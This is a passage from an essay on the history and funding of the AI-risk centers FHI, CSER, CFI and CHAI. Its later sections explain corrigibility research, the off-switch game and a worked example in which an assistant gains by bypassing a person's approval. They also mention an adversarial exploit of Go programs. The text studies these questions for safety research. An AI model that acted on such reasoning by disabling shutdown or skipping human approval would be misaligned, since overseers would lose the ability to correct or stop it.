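CHAI relied on one donor, Open Philanthropy, from the beginning. Russell already had money from the Leverhulme Trust, FLI and DARPA, but he had committed most of it and would not have announced a center without much more. He estimated that CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant was $1.1 million a year, or between half and three-quarters of the first-year estimate.

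Russell had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. An award from the country's main public funder of computer science would have impressed his colleagues far more than a private gift. But Open Philanthropy knew these grants were very competitive and did not expect a decision until some months after January 2017, so it made its own grant in August 2016. It knew of no other funder likely to give a large sum soon, and thought a long commitment would help Russell recruit.

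Besides thinking highly of Russell, Open Philanthropy hoped that a center would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps choose it as a career, and would let those already working on it spend more time on it. It also wanted its money to give the work legitimacy, hoping that a well-funded center at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI.

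Open Philanthropy supported this plan with its own unfinished research on field-building, which had given it the impression that new academic centers were very common when philanthropists succeeded in creating a field. This is limited evidence without a comparison to failed efforts, which may have included just as many new centers.

Open Philanthropy recorded its 50% forecast about CHAI's spending and reputation so that it could later check its own judgment, but it is unclear whether anyone ever scored it. The two years ended in August 2018, and neither Open Philanthropy's page on the grant nor its notice of the later renewal gives a result. A score would not have been very informative anyway. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so its score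 is useful only as part of an average over many forecasts. CHAI's actual spending in 2018 and the advisers' opinion of CHAI would be more interesting.

Open Philanthropy recommended a second five-year grant in 2021, which suggests that it was satisfied. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* gives the amount as $11,955,246, more than twice the first. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. The grant averages about $2.4 million a year, so it alone would have met the forecast's spending target of $2 million a year, though three years late. The figure includes an update from April 2024, so the original award may have been different.

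### Did donors buy the field its place?

In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER criticized their own field in *Democratising Risk*. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. This approach values the future mainly for what advanced technology could make of it. Few people share that outlook, so Cremer and Kemp objected to letting it determine which risks scholars study and how. They wanted a wider range of approaches and more democratic ways of deciding what to do about the risks.

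When the paper appeared, Cremer wrote in a post that senior scholars had privately warned her and her co-author that they could lose funding if they criticized leading figures in effective altruism. She called for organizations in the field to depend less on donors from that movement and on technology billionaires.

In July 2023, the *Washington Post* brought the argument to a much larger audience, reporting that a few rich technology donors, largely through Open Philanthropy, were paying to spread concern about an AI catastrophe at elite universities. Its main example was Stanford, and it focused particularly on student groups and fellowships. All four centers had been open for years by then, so the article is better evidence of how donors enlarged the field than of how the field first entered universities.

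Open Philanthropy's explanations of its grants support part of the charge. It described CHAI as a way to establish the field, and listed "values aligned with effective altruism" among the strengths of FHI's researchers. A donor who picks researchers for their values doesn't need to tell them what to conclude, which makes the donor's influence hard to detect.

One reply is that the centers also won competitive grants. CFI's grant is a strong example, but FHI's European grants are much weaker examples because they were for other subjects. CSER tried to win a competitive grant and failed. At CHAI, the competitive money went to Russell before the center existed, and it was far less than Open Philanthropy gave.

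Another reply is that donors have always paid for much academic research. The University of Cambridge says on a fundraising page that it owes its excellence to the generosity of its supporters. Even the Leverhulme money came originally from one rich man. But Lord Leverhulme died 90 years before the Trust chose CFI, so he had no part in choosing the subject. Tallinn and Moskovitz, or their advisers, chose to support it because they thought it important. The precedent shows that private money is normal in universities, but Cremer and Kemp were objecting to how few people decided where it went.

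FHI's experience suggests that academic funders, and not only donors, can distort research. Sandberg complained that academic grants pushed the institute into work it thought less important, whereas Open Philanthropy's general support let it follow its own judgment. But researchers naturally feel free when a donor agrees with them, and this freedom is of little use to a colleague who wants to study something the donor does not care about. Cremer and Kemp were able to publish their criticism from FHI and CSER, which is evidence of some independence, although they needed some courage to do it if Cremer's account is right.

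Donors helped these centers gain acceptance, but to say they bought it would overstate their role. At Oxford, they helped establish FHI and paid for its growth, but they could not make the faculty hire anyone. Donors were most successful when they backed people a university already respected, such as Russell at Berkeley and the center's champions at Cambridge. Their money largely determined which subject those people had the staff and time to pursue.

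### Money for the surviving centers in 2026

The three surviving centers have all outlived, or are about to outlive, the grants that established them. The first to do so was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose Templeton project ended in 2018. CSER says it now belongs to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the university launched in 2023 and which also houses CFI.

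CFI opened in 2016 with ten years of Leverhulme money, and CHAI's second grant was for five years from 2021, so both commitments run out in or around 2026. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, could renew CHAI's grant again. This would keep researchers in their posts but leave the center as dependent on one donor as it was when it opened.

CFI cannot easily repeat its 2015 success. The Trust's next contest for research centers opens in February 2027, and a university can still lead only one bid. According to C2D3's *Restricted Call*, a notice from a data science center at Cambridge, the Trust required in a round after CFI's that new centers not duplicate existing work on a comparable scale. If the same rule applies in 2027, anyone proposing a center on the future of AI would have to explain what it could add to the one the Trust has already paid for.

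## Philosophy and the humanities as a home

In 2015 Cambridge chose to support a £10 million bid from a humanities institute and a center it housed, which a philosopher had co-founded. FHI had begun in a philosophy faculty ten years earlier. So three of the four centers started among philosophers.

One reason is that the founders already worked in philosophy, and an academic who wants to open a center usually starts with his own department. Bostrom had spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy before he started FHI, and Price took up his Cambridge chair in philosophy in October 2011, a few months before he began planning CSER.

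Philosophers also had suitable tools. Researchers could not experiment on a machine more capable than people, but they could ask how bad a catastrophe would be and how to judge the chance of something that has never happened. The first question belongs to ethics, and Derek Parfit's work had made it familiar. S. J. Beard, who came to CSER from philosophy, discussed Parfit's influence on the study of existential risk in Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*. The second question is partly about the foundations of probability, which the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* page listed first among Bostrom's research subjects.

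"Anthropic Shadow" (2010), which Bostrom wrote with Sandberg and Milan Ćirković, is a good example of what these tools could do. It describes a bias in the geological record. People can only live on a planet whose past allowed them to exist, so they will find few traces of the kinds of catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that a planet has a 50% chance of suffering a certain catastrophe, and that only one in ten of the planets it strikes goes on to have observers. Of 1,000 planets, 500 escape, and 50 of the other 500 have observers anyway. That makes 550 planets with scientists on them, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance that observers appear despite it, the share is

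PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The share approaches zero as Q does, even if P is large. A past without the worst events is therefore poor evidence that we are safe from them. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the paper, and its editors named it the best of the year, according to the University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*.

This work needed no laboratory. FHI's first grant paid for a few people for three years, a small budget by the standards of experimental physics, and the equipment Sandberg insisted on was more whiteboards. Philosophers had suitable tools for the work, but statisticians and economists have many of the same ones, so the founders' jobs were probably a bigger reason that it found a home in philosophy.

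### FHI's two homes at Oxford

In its early years the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) described itself as part of both the Faculty of Philosophy and the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School. The faculty gave it a place in an established discipline. The School, which had provided its first funding, cut across Oxford's faculties and colleges. The School's other institutes worked on more specific problems, and Sandberg writes that FHI's role was to look out for long-term issues that none of them covered. This gave FHI a clear job in the School, even though it looked eccentric among philosophers. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* lists philosophy as only one of the institute's tools, along with mathematics and science.

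The School also gave FHI a way to work with people from other subjects. From 2011 to 2014 Bostrom directed its Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne produced their estimate there that automation might threaten 47% of jobs, which is widely cited but, Sandberg thinks, also widely misunderstood. The programme brought in the philosopher Vincent Müller, whom Sandberg credits with much of the success of FHI's conferences on AI. In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell gave the keynote and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took part.

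FHI's closest neighbor was the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which opened in 2003. Sandberg recalls that FHI "incubated inside and alongside" it for a long time. They shared offices in Littlegate House for the first few years and stayed close until FHI moved out in 2021. Practical ethics usually deals with present decisions, such as how to treat a patient. According to Sandberg, the two groups agreed that it could also cover global policy and the interests of future generations. Philosophers who had never heard of existential risk would have known what a center for practical ethics did, so the arrangement made it easier for them to see what kind of institute FHI was.

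### Work that philosophers could recognize

FHI and the Uehiro Centre shared Oxford's part of ENHANCE, the European Union's project on human enhancement. They studied cognitive enhancement, such as the use of drugs to improve memory or concentration. The topic raised questions that philosophers could readily understand, such as whether a student who takes such a drug before an exam is cheating. It was FHI's most respectable early subject, but it also appealed to transhumanists, including Bostrom and Sandberg, and so was one of the subjects that made outsiders suspicious.

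By July 2007, FHI listed 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, five books, 20 reprints and translations, and 32 papers in preparation. Journals take a long time to publish papers, so the researchers had probably begun some of these before they joined. Bostrom was also unusually prolific and had written about 100 papers and articles by FHI's 2008 conference. The list gave the faculty something to judge, but it is better evidence of how hard the institute tried to look like a normal research group than of how much four people could write in less than two years.

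Hiring worked in a similar way, because outside members of the appointment panels had to understand what a candidate produced. Sandberg's interview in July 2005 suggests that this didn't rule out other disciplines. He had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, and *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025) describes how he explained some of it to the faculty's staff and told them that he could also design websites. He had just finished an exhibition project that explained the brain to everyone "from kindergarten kids to professors", which was probably good practice for the interview.

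Sandberg thinks this effort had drawbacks. He writes that FHI's researchers felt strong pressure to produce academically legible papers and sometimes had to study less relevant topics "just to pay the bills and fit in" with their surroundings. He is judging relevance by FHI's later priorities, but enhancement was one of its main interests in 2006, and Sandberg kept working on the ethics of neuroscience after the institute as a whole had moved on. A faculty member could also reply that these papers proved FHI's staff could do serious research.

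But around 2010, FHI freely chose to begin winding down its research on cognitive enhancement. According to Sandberg, academics and the public were still very interested in the ethics of enhancement, but FHI had decided that its likely effects over the next few years were minor compared with catastrophic risks and AI. A department that chose its topics to gain citations would have had good reason to continue.

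Some FHI researchers continued to work on philosophy, including moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. Bostrom proposed treating the theories like parties in a parliament, giving each seats in proportion to how likely it is to be correct, and letting them bargain. Toby Ord applied a similar idea to people who disagree. A vegetarian might give money to fight poverty if a friend who cares more about poverty gives up meat, and both would think the world was better as a result. Ord published his paper on this in *Ethics* and other work on moral uncertainty, written with colleagues, in *Noûs* and the *Journal of Philosophy*, all among the discipline's most selective journals.

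Philosophy also gave FHI a respectable way to question its own reasoning. In a short 2009 paper in *Analysis*, "Pascal's Mugging", Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a reward. However small a chance Pascal gives this, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the deal look worthwhile. FHI's main argument, the case for studying unlikely catastrophes, can go wrong in the same way, and Sandberg acknowledges the connection.

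### A humanities institute as host at Cambridge

Price's Cambridge centers were more loosely connected to the Faculty of Philosophy. He held his chair there and was academic director of both CSER and CFI, according to a biographical note by Price and Connelly. But CRASSH hosted CSER. NetIAS's *Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities* explains that Cambridge founded CRASSH in 2001 to get scholars in its many arts, humanities and social science departments talking to one another, and to build links with the sciences.

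This suited CSER because CRASSH exists to connect subjects and had no single discipline to defend. It had little reason to ask, as a philosophy faculty reasonably might, whether a biologist's work on engineered diseases counted as philosophy. CSER nevertheless described its aims in scientific terms. The University of Cambridge's *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* listed them as developing "a new science of existential risk" and working out procedures for investigating and reducing such risks. It also described a management committee and an international advisory board.

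CRASSH listed CSER's staff as its own. CRASSH's *Haydn Belfield* page includes CSER's academic project administrator from January 2017 to June 2018 among the institute's people. The Faculty of Philosophy would probably have been a less comfortable host, since CSER soon employed people from many fields. FHI had the same mix of staff, but it belonged to a faculty that judged them as philosophers.

CSER still did work that philosophers would recognize as theirs. Currie (2018), in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, asked what kind of science could study such risks well. He argued that it would have to be creative, in a sense he defined, and that scientists currently have little incentive to work that way. He was taking up the question about reputation that Price had raised while planning the center, but he addressed it with an argument in the philosophy of science, which referees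 could assess without believing in any particular catastrophe.

### Broad remits and neutral names

CSER's broad remit also helped, since people could support the center without agreeing about AI. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* lists AI as only one of four research areas. In a national research assessment, Cambridge used climate change as one of its main examples of CSER's impact. Partha Dasgupta, CSER's chair, had co-organized the 2014 Vatican meeting that Rees also cited, and afterward urged the pope to speak about climate change. The example had little to do with CSER's own research staff, who had not arrived yet, but a center that studied only AI could not have used it.

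CFI's interest in present as well as future AI had a similar effect, so only one of its several programs focused on long-term risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh directed that program, which was called AI: Futures and Responsibility, a name with no reference to catastrophe.

The centers' names may also have made a difference. "Future of Humanity" and "Future of Intelligence" describe a subject without implying that anything will go wrong. "Existential Risk" refers to a danger, and CSER was the center that attracted the Terminator headlines. But this is weak evidence, because CFI opened four years later, when Bostrom's book had made the subject familiar and the news was about a large grant. CRASSH also took CSER in despite its name. I suspect a broad remit mattered more, because it gave colleagues something to do at a center as well as making the center sound better.

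Some people in the field thought the centers gave up too much in these compromises. Oliver Habryka complained most harshly, but Ó hÉigeartaigh, who defended the centers, had also found CSER's board of professors constraining. The founder whose views were closest to his own took a hands-off role. By 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh could see how much this might limit what he could achieve, and he talked to Bostrom about resigning, but Bostrom persuaded him to stay. Ó hÉigeartaigh later thought that if he had wanted to carry out his own vision, he should have become a professor first and started something smaller.

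But he did not think the centers had been bad for the world, and he conceded that some of their departures from his vision were probably improvements. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp complained of nearly the opposite, that the field drew on too few points of view. Admitting only people who already agreed about AI to a center would have made that problem worse.

### Two measures of good work

Oxford's philosophers and FHI disagreed about what research was for. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that attracted many citations, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". For example, the blog Overcoming Bias, which FHI launched in 2006, became a forum for discussing rationality and the future and led to the website LessWrong, but it was worth almost nothing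 by the faculty's measure.

Bostrom set out to protect his staff from that measure. They had no teaching duties and felt less pressure over the years to publish in the usual places. This freed them to work on questions that no journal covered, but journals also check quality, and it is unclear what replaced that check. Bostrom kept a score for FHI on a whiteboard, which rose over time and fell after setbacks. He told Ough that its workings were "shrouded in mystery". He was obviously half joking, but a number that only the director understood could not have satisfied a skeptical philosopher who asked how FHI knew its ideas were good.

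The faculty and FHI also had different ideas about hiring. As Bostrom described it, the faculty would look for someone to teach ancient philosophy, then look for another when that person retired 40 years later. FHI wanted to change its research whenever it found a more important question. Bostrom was caricaturing the faculty, which did need someone to teach ancient philosophy to its students. Any philosophy department would have found it hard to plan around an institute whose next subject might be insurance or pandemics.

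The two measures were partly compatible. The UK's national research assessment, which affects universities' public funding, also gives departments credit for influence outside academia, and FHI had plenty. When Oxford submitted Bostrom's work on existential risk to the 2014 assessment under philosophy, it listed his advice to insurers and governments and a BBC article that had 1.2 million readers in one day. As evidence of the research's quality, it cited where the work had been published. Cambridge also submitted CSER's work under philosophy in 2021.

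| Submission | Works cited | In a philosophy journal | Mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford on FHI, 2014 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cambridge on CSER, 2021 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The only work on AI they cited was a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on threats such as computer-assisted hacking and propaganda. Both universities were willing to present catastrophe as a subject for philosophers, but neither cited a work mainly about AI escaping human control. Oxford had fewer such works to choose from, since *Superintelligence* was not yet out. The submissions are good evidence that the universities accepted the centers' wider research, but much weaker evidence of what they thought of long-term AI risk.

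### Senior experts and skeptical engineers

The faculty's standards were a bigger obstacle when FHI looked for senior staff. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior person whose discipline belonged to another faculty. An established machine learning researcher, for example, would have needed approval from philosophers who could not easily judge the work, and would have had an unusual place in the university. He adds that Oxford's preference for conventional careers, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university, counted against minorities and in some cases practically prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

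Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, was one of FHI's senior researchers for many years, and the institute eventually employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. But most of the non-philosophers were junior, so FHI had few people with the rank to speak for it in Oxford's science departments. Such people would have been useful later, when the institute was looking for another host.

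Being based in philosophy also made it hard for a center to persuade people who built AI. A philosopher might show that a machine with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous, but an engineer could accept the whole argument and still regard it as commentary, because it included no program to run or result to reproduce. AI practitioners' doubts were reasonable in FHI's early years, before it hired any technical AI safety researchers.

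However, engineers did pay attention to some of the centers' work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which CSER wrote with FHI after a joint workshop, recommended more caution about publishing AI research. In early 2019 the AI company OpenAI delayed the release of some of its results. Cambridge credits the report with this delay, but the university was arguing for its own influence, and OpenAI may have had other reasons as well. At FHI, Owain Evans and two younger researchers helped create a test of whether AI systems answer truthfully, which Ough says major developers still use. Engineers could run the test on their own systems regardless of their opinion of philosophers. FHI's staff had also begun to publish at AI conferences, where computer scientists would judge the work by their own standards.

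## Computer science as a home

Computer scientists founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), so it did not have to approach them from another discipline. When it opened in August 2016, Stuart Russell had been at Berkeley for 30 years and had chaired its department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. The concern about long-term AI risk now came from people who built AI systems and taught others to build them. CHAI's *Our People* describes the research of every founding investigator except Joseph Halpern, whom Open Philanthropy listed as a professor of computer science.

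| Investigator | University in 2016 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | AI, including probabilistic reasoning and planning |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | Robotics and machine learning |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Human-robot interaction |
| Tom Griffiths | Berkeley | Psychology and cognitive science |
| Bart Selman | Cornell | Automated reasoning and planning |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | Computer science |
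| Michael Wellman | Michigan | Computational markets and game theory |
| Satinder Singh Baveja | Michigan | Reinforcement learning |

Dragan was an assistant professor and the others were associate or full professors, so CHAI had senior researchers from the start without having to appoint any. FHI, which was part of the philosophy faculty, could rarely get senior researchers from other disciplines. But the eight at CHAI all had other research to do, so their affiliation did not guarantee that they would spend much time on AI risk.

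Some of CHAI's proposed topics went beyond conventional computer science. Open Philanthropy listed ways for machines to learn people's goals from text and video, but also how to handle goals with partly defined terms, such as "health" and "death", how to allow for human inconsistency, and what an ideal system of values would be like. Philosophers have long worked on versions of the last three questions, but CHAI would eventually need answers precise enough for a machine to use.

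A computer science department also has doctoral students. Conn reported that at the launch Russell hoped to start training "the researchers who will take this forward". Four years later CHAI had roughly 25 doctoral students, nine faculty investigators and a staff of five, according to Russell's *2020 Progress Report*. A Berkeley doctorate in computer science was a good qualification even for employers with no interest in AI risk. CHAI (2021) announced that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on several of its early papers, had become an assistant professor at MIT. Of the four recent graduates in Russell's *Progress Report* (2023), one became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, one joined the AI company DeepMind, one stayed at Berkeley as a postdoc and one went to FAR.AI, a new organization for AI safety research.

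### Learning what people want by watching them

Much of CHAI's early work grew out of a technique that Russell had helped develop long before the center existed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores the machine's actions, and the machine learns by trial and error to score highly. This works well in games with clear rules, but in other settings people tend to leave things they care about out of the reward function. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of dirt it picks up could score highly by dropping the dirt and picking it up again.

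In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell and Andrew Ng described in a 2000 paper, the machine instead watches what a person does and infers what reward the person is probably pursuing. Suppose a kitchen robot thinks a cook is equally likely to be making soup or salad. Cooks reach for an onion first 80% of the time when they want soup and 20% of the time when they want salad. If the cook reaches for an onion first, the robot should put the chance of soup at 80% and can start heating the water.

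The standard version assumes that the cook behaves as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) dropped this assumption in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described a game in which the human and the robot both try to maximize the human's reward, but only the human knows at first what it is, so the human has a reason to teach. A cook might start with an ingredient that only one recipe uses, even if another would be more convenient. The researchers proved that what would be best for the human to do alone is not, in general, best for the pair.

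This turned a vague ambition, getting machines to want what people want, into a problem with a definition and a correct answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed how to convert the game into a kind of planning problem AI researchers already knew, in which a machine must act on incomplete information. Others could then improve the method without accepting any argument about catastrophe. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2018)* made the method faster and applied it to a cooking task with three ingredients and a varying number of recipes. Cooks who chose their actions partly to inform the robot helped it learn faster. The paper acknowledged that this was still far from solving the problem in the real world.

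### The off-switch game

The question of whether a machine would let people turn it off was older. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In 2008 the researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine would have a reason to avoid being turned off whatever its goal, since it could not achieve the goal once it was off. Russell put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Others replied that no machine would resist unless somebody had programmed it to preserve itself. Both sides relied mostly on informal arguments.

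The first attempt to formalize how a machine could be made to let people correct it or shut it down came from outside computer science departments. At an AI conference workshop in 2015, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong of FHI and two co-authors presented a paper on this property, which they called corrigibility. The best they could do was make a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

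The Berkeley group tried a different approach. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that is trying to help a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot has a possible action in mind. It can disable its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

An invented example shows why waiting can be best for the robot. Let U be the action's value to the human. The robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its choices are worth:

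- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a human who knows the value of U: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth more because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the human, and it treats the human's decision as information about what that is, so it doesn't need to be programmed to value obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does better by disabling the switch, and does strictly better by waiting as long as it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

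Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever value U has. The human then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e.

Waiting is worth more than acting at once, which is worth 2, only if e is below 0.4. A human who pressed the switch at random would be wrong half the time, and waiting would then be worth 1.

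The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted. In this example, with equal stakes, it should defer as long as the human makes mistakes less often than it would. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good should defer only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time. If the robot is certain, any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting, which is dangerous if the robot is wrong but sensible if it is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car that should not offer a big red off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

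Designers cannot avoid the danger just by making every robot doubt itself. Suppose a robot's action is good 90% of the time and its human errs 20% of the time. Acting is worth 8 on average, and waiting for the human's decision is worth 7. If the designers make the robot believe the action is good only 60% of the time, it will wait and lose 1 on average. People might gladly accept that loss for safety, but a company might be less willing if its competitor's robot did not wait.

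### What the game leaves out

The game has one decision, one robot and one human, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a robot with other ways of learning might disable the switch, find out more about what the human wants and then decide for itself.

Other researchers soon questioned the remaining assumptions. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that a programming error in the robot's model of human rewards could remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The objection is serious because people want an off switch mainly in case the programmers have made a mistake. CHAI accepted the point. Russell wrote in 2020 that a machine with a faulty starting assumption could wrongly conclude that it already knew people's preferences perfectly, and would then still resist being switched off.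 He thought the game had "taken a bite out of" the problem.

The human in the game also knows everything relevant that the robot knows, which is least likely to be true of a very capable machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, who were all at CHAI and included Russell, removed this assumption. In their example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

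| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0. The average value is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking, since that code does little harm on the wrong system, and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an assistant can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person even when their aims are identical. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, sometimes makes the assistant defer less often.

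The result weakens the original reassurance, but it also shows how much the discussion had changed since 2015, when people disagreed about whether a machine would care about being switched off. *AGI Safety Literature Review (2018)* compared three technical approaches to the problem: making a machine indifferent to being switched off, making it behave as if that will never happen, and making it uncertain about its goals, as in the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* had extended the original result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents (2025)* proves that, under its assumptions, no machine that maximizes a single reward can meet all the conditions for corrigibility set out in 2015. It proposes using several separate rewards in a strict order of priority instead.

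If researchers can prove each other's assumptions about a problem inadequate, it is a normal research problem, even if nobody has solved it. But many of the people doing this work were already worried about AI, so their work is weaker evidence of what the rest of the field thought. The 2017 extension, for example, grew out of a MIRIx workshop, part of a series named after Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI.

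### Publishing where engineers would read it

CHAI wanted its approach to become normal in mainstream AI, beyond what Russell called a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". It therefore submitted most of its papers to the most selective general conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics. The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning appeared in 2016 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the off-switch paper appeared in 2017 at a major AI conference. In 2020 Russell and Peter Norvig included most of the technical material from CHAI's main papers in the fourth edition of their textbook, which almost 1,500 universities used. Students could now learn about controlling advanced AI in an ordinary course.

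FHI had started to do something similar while based in philosophy. Sandberg writes that its members began to attend and publish at AI conferences regularly, partly out of interest and partly because AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau published "Safely Interruptible Agents" at a conference on uncertainty in AI. They found conditions under which some learning methods reach the same best behavior whether or not people keep interrupting the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cited the result as complementary to their own. A center could therefore publish computer science without being in a computer science department.

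Sandberg thinks these papers helped establish technical AI safety as a credible field, and Russell makes the same claim for CHAI's papers, though both were describing their own centers' success. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count of papers at three leading machine learning conferences, suggests that any effect was slow. In 2019, three years after CHAI opened, only 9 of 2,701 accepted papers were about AI safety. The number rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024 and 999 at the first two of the three conferences in 2026, where they made up 8.3% of accepted papers. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so it may have missed early work that mentioned human preferences but not safety.

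Interest increased most after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when many more researchers could use a capable system. The centers could hardly have caused that increase, but they had already supplied definitions, methods and a few trained researchers.

Engineers were probably more impressed by results they could try for themselves. In 2023 CHAI researchers and their collaborators published a method, which anyone could test, for beating Go programs that normally play far better than any human. It used what Russell called "a silly strategy that no human would fall for". The result showed that a system could be excellent in ordinary play and still have a serious weakness its designers had missed, though it did not show that such a system could cause a catastrophe.

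### Problems that are hard to formalize

The off-switch game gives the switch to one human. In practice, a company might own the machine and profit from it, while the people at risk have no access to the switch. A mathematical model could include some of this, but it would not settle who ought to decide. Russell acknowledged in 2020 that the simple game treats the human race as a single player, and that acting for many people raises questions from moral philosophy and the social sciences. He had just taught a graduate course on the subject with professors of economics and philosophy. CHAI has since announced a paper by its doctoral student Rachel Freedman, Wes Holliday and others on handling conflicting human feedback with social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences.

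CHAI also engaged with politics. Russell met officials from several governments in 2022 and 2023, and Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the center, co-wrote a brief on social media algorithms for a US Supreme Court case. One of CHAI's research fellows, Brian Judge, has a doctorate in political science. But most of CHAI's publications were technical, whereas the AI governance team became FHI's largest. The centers' different academic homes may explain this, but so may their founders' interests.

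Conference records show the same emphasis across the field. Of the 2,328 safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and 26 were about policy and governance. Policy research has its own journals, so few such papers would be expected at machine learning conferences, but a young computer scientist who needs conference papers to get a job also has little reason to write about institutions. *Whose Safety? (2026)* also found that safety papers relied on benchmarks and the internals of models, and seldom used evidence from people, audits or AI systems in use.

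### How much safety research universities still do

Universities still produce a large share of the papers on AI safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared six US universities, including Berkeley, with five leading AI companies. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities produced 795 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI and the companies produced 383, so the universities accounted for about two-thirds of the combined total. The comparison leaves out nonprofits and every other university, and "reliability" covers much that has little to do with catastrophe.

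Companies had much more influence per paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found authors from Google DeepMind on 107 conference papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. Together these make up at most about a tenth of the roughly 2,300 papers it could check. But companies and nonprofits often publish reports and blog posts instead of conference papers, so these counts understate their research.

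In the same count, links to known safety organizations and funders, including some companies and academic institutes, were found in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked. Most of the recent growth therefore came from researchers outside the groups that had built the field. Many were presumably at universities, although the count does not separate them from researchers at other companies.

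Universities also connect the other institutions. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped co-authorship in 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three institutions with the most papers, but elite universities were more central to the network. The researchers chose the papers by hand, partly from CHAI's reading list, and nonprofit training programs often use academics as mentors. Both facts could make universities look more important than they are.

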